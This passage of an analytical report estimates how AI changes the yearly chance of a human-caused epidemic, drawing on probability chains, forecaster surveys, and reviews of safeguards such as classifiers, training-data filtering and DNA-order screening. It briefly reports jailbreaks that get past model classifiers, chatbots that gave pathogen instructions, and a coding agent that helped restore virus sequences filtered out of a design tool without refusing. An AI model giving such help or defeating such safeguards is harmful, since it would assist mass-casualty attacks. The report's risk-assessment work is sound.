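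A laboratory trial of trained biologists would improve these numbers most. Experts differ from each other much more than novices do, so a simple comparison of two groups would need a lot of people. Researchers could instead have each biologist do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare the two results. The tasks would need to be harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work, as in the Active Site trial.

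That trial cost \$1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR considers the shortage of people who can run such studies a bigger obstacle than the money. It suggests running a new round about every six months. At that pace the results would lag behind the best closed models, but they might arrive before open-weight models of similar ability are widespread.

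## Turning biological uplift into an annual probability

Uplift is a ratio, but the sum over routes requires a yearly rate. To convert uplift into a rate, an analyst has to estimate how many people could attempt an attack, how many of them would, how many would succeed, and how often a success would start an epidemic. AI may change several of these numbers at once.

### A chain for lone attackers

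Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds such a chain for individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The attackers make a virus that spreads between people, and an epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 within three years. The yearly rate is

$$h_{\text{lone}} = E\sum_g A_g\,L_g\,O_g\,R_g$$

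The sum runs over three groups $g$ with different levels of training. For each group:

- $A$ is the number of people who could afford the equipment, at \$10,000 to \$100,000.
- $L$ is the share who could make a virus as complex as influenza in a working laboratory.
- $O$ is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.
- $R$ is the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year.

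$E$ is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20% for everyone.

In Righetti's main AI scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make influenza within three months by 10 percentage points. Expert judges also rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Arrows in the table mark the inputs that change.

| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
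|---|---|---|---|
| People ($A$) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus ($L$) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles ($O$) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Resulting chance of a capable attacker per year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

Adding the last row and multiplying by 20% gives 0.16% a year without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's simulations, which draw each input from a range, give medians of 0.15% without AI (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with AI (0.15% to 13%). Estimated deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti puts the cost of the extra 12,000 deaths at about \$100 billion.

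Righetti's tables label $O$ as the share of attackers caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. The summary table also gives 33% for the two less trained groups, while the detailed tables give 26%.

### How much of the increase a trial would measure

The trial in this scenario would measure only one of the changes. Adding them one at a time shows how much each contributes:

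| Change, added to those above it | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Graduates become twice as likely to try | 0.82% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.94% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises tenfold and they become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The 10-point rise alone accounts for about a third of the increase. The rest comes from Righetti's judgements about what else would happen if AI were that good. For example, people might be more willing to try if they thought they could succeed. That is plausible, but a trial of laboratory skill could not confirm it.

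Help with planning doesn't appear in the table because Righetti leaves $O$ unchanged. AI would make the practical obstacles easier to overcome, but the people it newly enables would be less capable on average than the few who can make a virus without it. Righetti assumes these two effects roughly cancel.

### Where the inputs come from

The number of people is the best-supported input because it starts from US data on degrees and wealth. The estimate of laboratory success is much less certain. Some experts told Righetti that even a PhD biologist would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources.

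Graduates' success rate is low partly because few would persist. Righetti assumes that of those who put in a month, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Yet the forecasts behind the model imply that 63% of successful graduates would have worked for at least a year. An eight-week trial like Active Site's provides little evidence about these people. It provides more about the larger number who would give up early, but AI would have to speed up their work a great deal to make them dangerous.

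The share of capable people who would try an attack is the weakest input. Righetti found about two cases over 30 years in which science graduates might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, which suggests a rate of 0.01 per million per year. Attempts to assassinate US presidents are about ten times as common. Some surveyed forecasters gave figures as high as 100 per million for PhD biologists. That rate would produce two attackers a year among 20,000 PhDs able to carry out an attack, which is hard to believe when no terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic.

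The 20% for $E$ combines a 40% chance that known designs include one capable of causing an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up. This estimate relies heavily on private conversations with experts, so outsiders can't check it properly.

### What moves the answer most

Each row below changes one input across Righetti's range and keeps the others at their central values without AI.

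| Input | Range | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| PhDs who would try, per million | 0.03 to 3 | 0.05% to 1.25% |
| Graduates who would try, per million | 0.003 to 0.3 | 0.13% to 0.44% |
| Number of PhDs | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.07% to 0.36% |
| PhDs' laboratory success | 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.34% |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.32% |
| Graduates' laboratory success | 0.1% to 4% | 0.13% to 0.26% |

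Uncertainty about the motives of PhD biologists is therefore larger than the effect of AI in the main scenario. Intelligence agencies may know more about those motives than the public.

PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. Although graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to one, Righetti assumes that each PhD is far more likely both to try and to succeed. Doubling PhDs' laboratory success would add 0.12 percentage points to the annual rate, compared with 0.03 for graduates. Under these assumptions, the critics who want developers to test trained biologists are right if uplift is modest. Novices become the main danger only if AI makes a large share of them capable.

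The effects of the inputs also multiply. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share of graduates who try rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

The headline figures are medians, but a timing model needs the average over the possible rates, which is higher because a few very high values raise it. If the simulated results are roughly log-normal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), the average rates would be about 0.35% a year without AI and 2.6% with it. Average deaths would be about four times the published figures, or roughly 8,000 a year without AI and 60,000 with it.

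Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were slightly lower, at 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. The reviewers had first read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, so their estimates support the model less than they appear to. Even so, some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

### Applying the chain to late 2026

Nobody has shown that AI meets the conditions of Righetti's scenario. The 2025 laboratory trial did not show this, but models have improved since then. The earlier working values for uplift therefore seem a better guide than either the trial or the scenario.

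If AI raises the chance of laboratory success by half for PhDs, doubles it for graduates and everyone else, and leaves motives unchanged, the annual probability rises from 0.16% to 0.26%, a multiplier of about 1.6. At the top of the earlier ranges, with a threefold uplift for PhDs and a fivefold uplift for the less trained groups, it reaches 0.57%, a multiplier of 3.5. Both cases assume that attackers get the models' full help.

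The multiplier, the ratio of the annual rate with AI to the rate without it, is more reliable than either rate. If everyone were ten times as likely to try, or a release half as likely to spread, both rates would change by the same factor and the multiplier would stay the same.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

Researchers can also ask people for the final probability directly. From December 2024 to February 2025, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. Participants then answered again for each of 13 levels of AI capability, assuming tests had shown AI reaching that level in early 2026.

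The median expert put the annual probability at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave a slightly higher baseline of 0.38%, but raised it only to 0.7% under the same condition.

They reacted much more strongly to a practical scenario in which AI helped 10% of non-experts make influenza, produced plausible attack plans, and let non-experts obtain restricted DNA 90% of the time. Superforecasters then put the risk at 3% and experts put it at 2.3%. Superforecasters seem to have distinguished more sharply than experts between answering virology questions and doing virology.

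The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, but at 1.5% if AI scored well on a written test, even though the first capability is more dangerous. The conditional forecasts therefore seem more useful as evidence that experts expect AI to raise the risk than as a ranking of capabilities.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies kept frontier models closed and protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase, but the 0.4% doesn't apply if developers release equally capable open-weight models.

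The starting figure of 0.3%, like the nuclear forecasts, already includes some risk from AI. Suppose an expert saw a 5% chance that AI would match the virologists by early 2026, and put the risk at 1.5% if it did and 0.3% overall. The expert's implied risk if it didn't would be about 0.24%. Since most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, the correction for the AI risk already included is probably small.

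### Is 1.5% the present rate?

OpenAI's o3 met the virology condition in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also met the condition of performing strongly on long written questions about making biological threats. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a 1.5% risk for 2028.

But a conditional forecast also depends on what else the forecaster thinks would be true if the condition were met. An expert who didn't expect this test result until after 2030 had to imagine AI advancing much faster than they had predicted, and might have assumed that it would be just as good at helping people in a laboratory. The 2025 laboratory trial gave that assumption little support.

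Parry and colleagues asked the 77 forecasters who had predicted the results of that trial to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. o3 had already met the virology condition when they answered, and their median estimate was still 0.3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.005% and 1%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

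This is good evidence against 1.5%, although a different panel answered a slightly broader question, which also included outbreaks that cause \$1 trillion in damage. Some of these forecasters may not have known about o3's score.

The forecasters would raise their estimates if AI gave more practical help. Their median forecast was 0.3% if a future trial found that 5% of novices succeeded with AI, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. So a tenfold rise in success raised the forecast about fourfold. Similarly, in Righetti's chain, increasing only the graduates' success elevenfold roughly triples the risk.

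For late 2026, about 0.4% a year seems a reasonable central estimate. It comes from interpolating linearly between the forecasts for 5% and 25% success, assuming AI doubles the success rate to 10%. The range is 0.2% to 1.5% because the trial results may have led forecasters to underestimate the risk from newer models.

None of these numbers is an observed frequency, and years without such an epidemic would be weak evidence of a low rate, as they are for nuclear war. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour an annual rate of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to one. Most of the evidence will have to come from trials, checks on who is trying to cause one, and records of smaller incidents.

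### Laboratory accidents, groups and state programmes

Righetti's chain leaves out laboratory accidents, state programmes, and groups of more than five, such as Aum Shinrikyo. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys cover human-caused epidemics, including accidental releases. Lone attackers account for 0.15% a year in Righetti's model, about half of the experts' 0.3%, which would leave the other half for all other human causes.

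That may be too little. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the rate of state attacks that kill more than 100,000 people at 0.5% a year, higher than the 0.38% that a later panel of superforecasters gave for all human causes. The estimates may conflict because the panels differed and because people tend to give a higher total when a survey asks about each cause separately.

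The baseline for accidents depends largely on two disputed cases. The 1977 influenza pandemic may have started with a laboratory or vaccine accident, and some people believe COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak. If just one of these was an accident, there has been one such epidemic in the 81 years since 1945, or about 1.2% a year. If neither was, there have been none.

AI could raise the accident rate by letting more laboratories do dangerous experiments, or lower it by helping them spot mistakes and replace some experiments with simulations. If AI doubled the amount of dangerous work and cut escapes per experiment by a quarter, the multiplier on the accident rate would be 1.5. There seem to be no trials measuring AI's effect on laboratory accidents, although AI companies could run them in ordinary laboratories with harmless microbes.

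AI may change the number of state biological weapons programmes more than each programme's chance of success. If AI made a programme cheap enough for two more states to join the five that already had one, the risk of a leak or an attack would rise by 40%, assuming each programme was equally dangerous. Anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, but a leak of a contagious agent could be much worse.

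Accidents probably make up a smaller share of the worst outcomes. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that deliberate misuse is much more likely than a well-intentioned accident to kill a large fraction of humanity. That seems right, because an attacker can choose a more dangerous pathogen or release it in several places. The split between accidents and misuse should therefore change with the severity threshold.

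### Newer forecasts

Most forecasts since mid-2025 cover broader events than a human-caused epidemic. In late 2025, the consensus forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7% chance that human bioengineering activities would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. This converts to about 1.8% a year, but it includes outbreaks among animals and plants.

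Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm by 2030. Spread evenly, that is about 2.8% a year for weapons of every kind. The article says that AI leaders privately fear an engineered pathogen most, though they describe it as plausible, not likely.

The most recent expert panel gave much lower probabilities, but for a much worse event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert in May and June 2026 gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI advanced rapidly, and 0.08% if it advanced slowly, or about 0.2% and 0.02% a year. These forecasts cover every way AI could cause such a disaster, so the biological part must be smaller.

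The panel also considered which AI-caused events might kill at least 50 people or do \$100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. People deliberately using AI as a weapon ranked lower. This ranking is consistent with concern about engineered pandemics, which could be rare and still account for many of the expected deaths.

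### Documented attempts involving AI

Evidence about how many people try to make biological weapons would be especially valuable, but most public reports concern requests to chatbots. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found hundreds of users around the world had asked AI models for help making pathogens more dangerous. In several cases the models gave detailed instructions. Maariv's *ChatGPT נפל בפח הכי פשוט* reports that companies blocked accounts but the authorities did not know what had happened.

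Righetti's inputs imply that fewer than three people a year worldwide spend a month or more trying to make an epidemic weapon. Hundreds of requests could be consistent with that, because many users are curious, writing fiction or testing the safeguards. If 300 users made such requests in a year and 1% were serious, that would be three people. If 10% were serious, it would be 30, and the model's annual probability would be about ten times too low. AI companies could help by investigating a sample of blocked accounts and publishing the share that showed signs of real preparation.

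The cases of scientists using Claude that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are more worrying, though the work may have been legitimate. *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026) cites Anthropic's misuse report from that month. Despite its title, the article refers to attempts to develop biological weapons, and the weapons it describes in detail are missiles that Houthi forces in Yemen were designing with Claude.

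We can use these cases to estimate how many people try, but not yet how often they succeed, because the public record doesn't show how far most attempts got or how many others went undetected.

### Ten-year risk

If the hazard rate stays at 0.3% a year for ten years, the area under the hazard curve is 0.03, and the chance of at least one epidemic is $1 - e^{-0.03}$, or 3.0%. If the rate rises evenly from 0.3% to 1.5% over the same period, it averages 0.9%, so the area is 0.09 and the chance is 8.6%.

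| Path of the annual rate | Chance of an epidemic within ten years |
|---|---|
| Constant 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Constant 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.3% for eight years, then 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Even climb to 1.5% over five years, then 0.4% once safeguards take effect | 6.3% |
| Even climb from 0.3% to 1.5% over ten years | 8.6% |
| 1.5% from the start | 13.9% |

Treating 1.5% as the present rate, rather than as what the rate might be in ten years, adds more than five percentage points. If the rate climbs evenly, the risk in the last year is about four times the risk in the first.

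### Matching the nuclear threshold

These figures are for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so they can't be added directly to the probabilities of nuclear wars that kill more than 10 million. Righetti's 90% range for an epidemic's death toll is 100,000 to 10 million, which leaves a 5% chance of a higher toll. On that basis, an annual probability of 0.3% falls to about 0.016% for epidemics that kill more than 10 million, and 1.5% falls to about 0.08%.

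The 2022 tournament points to a higher rate. Its forecasters put the annual probability of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, at 0.05% to 0.14%. They evidently thought a human-caused epidemic was much more likely to kill that many people than Righetti's range allows.

AI could also change how severe epidemics are. In a second scenario, Righetti supposes that AI also helps attackers identify new pandemic viruses. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the top of the range for deaths rises from 10 million to 100 million. If death tolls are log-normally distributed, the chance of more than 10 million deaths in a given year rises about sevenfold, from 0.05% to 0.4%. A model of only severe catastrophes should therefore weight AI's ability to discover new pathogens much more heavily than its ability to help novices.

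Until there is better evidence on severity, the tournament's 0.05% to 0.14% a year is the safer baseline for the combined sum, with multipliers taken from the chain. If lone attackers account for a fifth of the risk, with a multiplier of 1.6 for them and 1.1 for the other routes, the total rises by a factor of 1.2, to between 0.06% and 0.17% a year. If they account for half, it rises by a factor of 1.35, to between 0.07% and 0.19%.

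## Counting biological defences and safeguards

The multiplier of 1.6 for lone attackers assumes that they all get a model's full help and that defences stay as they are. Both assumptions probably make the rate too high. AI companies block some dangerous requests, DNA suppliers refuse some orders, and better vaccines or cleaner air would save lives after a release.

Safeguards and defences affect different terms in the sum over routes. Safeguards on AI models lower the multiplier for attacks, but at best they return it to 1, because they can only remove help that AI provides. Defences that work once a pathogen is spreading lower the death toll from every route, including natural pandemics. The multipliers should include only what AI changes, so the effect of masks that a government would have bought anyway belongs in the baseline rate.

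### Refusals and classifiers on hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can add classifiers, separate programs that scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on a model with and without classifiers. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%, and the model refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests. Persistent people can do better than machine-written prompts, and four got through all eight levels of a public challenge that followed.

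Let $a$ be the share of attackers who get full help despite the safeguards, and $k_{\text{full}}$ the multiplier if everyone got it. Then

$$k = 1 + a(k_{\text{full}} - 1)$$

With a $k_{\text{full}}$ of 1.6, the multiplier is 1.03 if 5% of attackers get past the safeguards and 1.3 if half do. Attackers can choose which model to use, so the share who get through, $a$, depends on the least protected model that is good enough. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) mentions a New York Times report from April in which chatbots told scientists how to make biological weapons, so some safeguards were still weak this year.

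Companies can update the safeguards on a hosted model within days or weeks, which is faster than any other measure here.

### The open-weight lag

None of these safeguards protects an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifiers and train away its refusals. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one.

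Suppose improving models would push the annual rate of large human-caused epidemics evenly from 0.3% to 1.5% over five years. A perfect safeguard on hosted models would delay the climb by only three months, because attackers could wait that long for an open-weight model of the same ability. With the safeguard, the annual rates over the five years would add up to 4.2 percentage points, compared with 4.5 without it. If open-weight models lagged by two years instead, the total with the safeguard would be 2.6.

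Open-weight models may lag hosted models by a different amount in biology than on general benchmarks, and the lag would grow if the developers of the strongest open-weight models stopped releasing them. But on present figures, an analyst shouldn't assume that safeguards on hosted models will hold down the annual hazard rate for years.

### Removing dangerous data before training

One reply is that developers can build a safeguard into the weights. If they remove documents about dangerous biology from the training data, the model never learns the material, and every downloaded copy lacks that knowledge too.

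The best evidence for this comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats, then tried to teach the models that material. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards had withstood. The filtering did no visible harm to other abilities.

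However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. An attacker who finds the right papers, or uses an agent to find them, can supply what the filter removed. Frontier models are also far larger than the filtered ones and may be able to work out missing facts from general biology.

Filtering looks weaker for biological design tools. In the weekend experiment by Righetti and colleagues, the developers of an open-weight model had left certain virus sequences out of its training data. The sequences were public, so an engineer with a coding agent could put them back, and the agent never refused. The retrained model clearly improved on those sequences, but its improvement on similar sequences it had not seen was smaller and not statistically significant, so the experiment shows a partial recovery at most.

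Filtering therefore works best when the missing data is hard to get. This is a reason to restrict new datasets on dangerous viruses, and Righetti and colleagues support a proposal to release the most worrying datasets only to approved users. Filtering also comes too late for models that people have already downloaded.

Nobody seems to have measured how much a filtered model helps a person in a laboratory. Researchers could find out by giving one group in the next novice trial a filtered open-weight model and another group the same model without the filter.

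### Access to biological design tools

The developer of a design tool can keep it on a server and check who users are before granting access. Righetti and colleagues favour this over filtering alone because it also works against people who are good at retraining models. A developer could set it up in a few months.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biological models for safety before release, but according to Righetti and colleagues, developers have done so for fewer than 2.5% of releases. There is no estimate of how many attackers would be stopped by access controls. These controls would mainly affect future tools, since many existing ones are already openly available.

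### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy synthetic DNA. A supplier that screens orders compares each one with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for buying it. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, so using an open-weight model doesn't bypass it. It also stops people who used no AI, so most of its effect belongs in the baseline.

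AI can weaken screening by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) found that screening software missed many such designs. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have been harmful.

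In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) later gave four updated tools a harder test, using redesigned sequences cut into short fragments. Two reliably caught fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still thinks suppliers will need methods that don't depend on comparing sequences.

A watermark could let a supplier recognise where a protein design came from, but only if the developer of the design tool had added it. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-generated proteins without damaging their function.

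Suppliers also have to use good screening software for it to help. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% applies to suppliers that screen, 72% of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order. An attacker who tried three suppliers at random would still have a 63% chance of finding at least one that didn't. Sentinel Bio therefore wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are weak. Reporting refused orders also matters, because the first refusal can then start an investigation.

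### Screening rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

No rule in force in any of the three yet requires every supplier to screen.

**United States.** The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must verify customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must not run any job that approved software hasn't cleared. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

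Privately funded buyers are exempt from the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. But lone attackers are unlikely to be spending federal grants, so the policy will affect them mainly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that American experts also have doubts about the policy because older benchtop machines remain in use and NIST may not get enough money to do its part.

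Two bills in Congress would also cover private buyers. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

Screening is still voluntary in Britain under DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). In July 2026 the government said it would decide within a year whether to make the guidance law. The Star reports that by August ministers were considering amending existing legislation.

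**European Union.** The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would make screening mandatory for everyone who sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect adoption in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions* reports that in June health ministers agreed on a companion directive but had only a first debate on the Act itself.

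American rules on synthetic DNA can affect suppliers abroad, because buyers in the United States make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases and foreign suppliers want their business. China has no national screening policy, though Mehta and Hopkins note that its largest suppliers say they follow an industry standard.

Mandatory rules should work much better than voluntary ones. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) cites a RAND Europe estimate that mandatory EU screening would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, about €6 for every euro spent, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found £3.50 of benefit per pound. Such estimates have to assume how likely an attack is, so they can't be used as evidence for the hazard rate.

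### Earlier detection

The first defence after a release is to detect it. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a pathogen that nobody thought to test for. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) reports that 18 hospital sites now use it for severe respiratory illness. The average time to diagnosis was seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests.

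If infections double every three days, starting the response two days earlier means about 37% fewer infections when it begins. But that happens only if an early patient reaches one of the 18 sites and officials act on the result. Britain also samples wastewater at 31 sites, but the system tests for 12 priority pathogens, so it could miss a new pathogen.

AI can pick unusual genetic sequences out of huge amounts of data. British officials already use it to predict which bird flu strains might infect people. The hospital sequencing network is slower to build. The government planned to expand it from 10 NHS trusts to as many as 30, and after a year it had reached 18 sites.

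### Vaccines and drugs

Faster vaccines could save the most lives. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) estimated that a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths. That is more than half of the 14.9 million excess deaths the World Health Organization estimates for 2020 and 2021.

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but no country authorised a fully tested vaccine until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between, and faster design does little to speed up either.

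AI could help more by designing vaccines before an outbreak. The UK government reports that a team at the University of Cambridge has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. It should protect against a family of viruses, initially coronaviruses, even after they mutate. If such a vaccine had already passed early safety trials when an outbreak began, it could save months. An attacker might still choose a pathogen from a family the vaccine doesn't cover.

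Drugs face similar limits. In 2020 a British trial found within about three months that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The drug was already decades old, so the advance came from testing it quickly. AI can suggest many more candidates, but hospitals still have to test them on patients.

### Clean air and masks

Filters and masks work against any airborne pathogen, including one designed with AI's help. The concentration of virus in a room is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces the air in it, so going from two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration to about a third. Suppose each infected person infects two others, and three-quarters of those infections come from shared indoor air. Cutting those indoor infections to a third halves total transmission, so each infected person infects only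 one other and the epidemic stops growing.

Protective equipment usually has a smaller effect across a whole population than in laboratory tests, because people don't use it all the time. A good respirator blocks at least 95% of small particles in a laboratory test. But *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022), a trial across Bangladeshi villages, found that a campaign that raised mask use from 13% to 42% cut confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. Most of the masks were surgical, not respirators, and more than half the people still wore no mask.

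AI has so far added little to physical defences against biological catastrophe. Governments can stockpile respirators in a year or two if factories have capacity, while improving ventilation in buildings across a country would take much longer. Both measures mostly lower the baseline hazard rate.

### Why attackers may move first

Help for attackers can spread with a software release, while most defences need factories, trials, laws and budgets.

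| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models catch up with the best public closed ones | About 3 months |
| First COVID-19 vaccine, from genetic sequence to authorisation | 11 months |
| US screening policy, from the order to write it to full effect | 29 months |
| UK screening guidance, from publication to a decision on making it law | Up to 33 months |
| EU screening law, from proposal to expected adoption | At least 12 months, plus time to take effect |

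By the time the American policy is fully in force, open-weight models will probably match closed models that companies have yet to release. Risk is therefore quite likely to be higher for a time, until defences catch up.

Attackers can't use a new model instantly, though, because they still have to buy equipment, learn techniques and repeat failed experiments. In Righetti's chain, this takes most successful graduates at least a year. The delay gives defenders some of their time back, unless AI also shortens the laboratory work.

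Some defences also keep their value as AI improves, so early spending on them makes particular sense. A more capable design tool may get around a list of dangerous sequences, but it can't easily design a virus that passes through a good filter. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's use in defence deserves at least as much attention as its dangers.

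### When the biological multiplier could fall below 1

Let $b_{\text{nat}}$ and $b_{\text{eng}}$ be the baseline rates for natural and engineered pandemics, $k_{\text{eng}}$ AI's multiplier on engineered ones after safeguards, and $\delta$ the factor by which AI-improved defences reduce both. Then

$$h_{\text{bio}} = \delta\,(b_{\text{nat}} + b_{\text{eng}}k_{\text{eng}})$$

AI lowers the total if $\delta$ is small enough to offset the extra attacks. The table uses the 2022 tournament's baselines for pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. The superforecasters' baselines are 0.05% a year each for natural and engineered pandemics, and the experts' are 0.11% for natural and 0.14% for engineered.

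| AI's multiplier on engineered pandemics | Cut needed to break even, superforecasters | Cut needed to break even, experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9% | 10% |
| 1.35 | 15% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 36% |
| 3 | 50% | 53% |

These are cuts in the rate of pandemics above the threshold, which can fall by a larger percentage than deaths do. If death tolls follow a log-normal distribution fitted to Righetti's range, 10% fewer deaths in every epidemic would cut the rate of epidemics that kill more than 10 million people by about 15%, and halving deaths would cut it by about two-thirds. The effect would be smaller if extremely deadly epidemics are more common than that range implies, as the tournament's forecasters believed.

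A 15% cut is achievable. If meeting the 100-day target would halve deaths, and AI accounted for a fifth of that improvement, AI would reduce deaths by about a tenth. But this requires factories and health services that can deliver vaccines on that schedule, and a pathogen that a vaccine can stop. Strong defences might also discourage attackers, though this probably applies more to states than to lone attackers who care little about the result. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), whose title reflects this idea, sets out a plan that ranges from model safeguards to detection and response.

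For late 2026, $\delta$ should stay at 1, because AI has improved few defences that are already in wide use. For the 2030s before the transition, 0.7 to 1 seems reasonable, where the lower end corresponds to about 20% fewer deaths per epidemic. If AI multiplies engineered pandemics by 1.2 to 3 in that period, the multiplier for all severe pandemics is between about 0.8 and 2. That multiplier is more likely to be above 1 early in the decade, and could fall below 1 later if governments start building defences soon.

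## Allowing for dependence between the risks

Some causes, such as hostility between great powers, can raise both the nuclear and biological hazard rates at once. One catastrophe can also set off another, and both hazards depend on how fast AI develops and who controls it. The estimates so far have treated the two hazards as if their causes were separate.

The two rates can still be added when the hazards are dependent, because the average of a total is always the sum of the averages. Dependence does affect other quantities, including the chance of suffering both disasters and the loss from delaying AI.

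### Hostility between great powers

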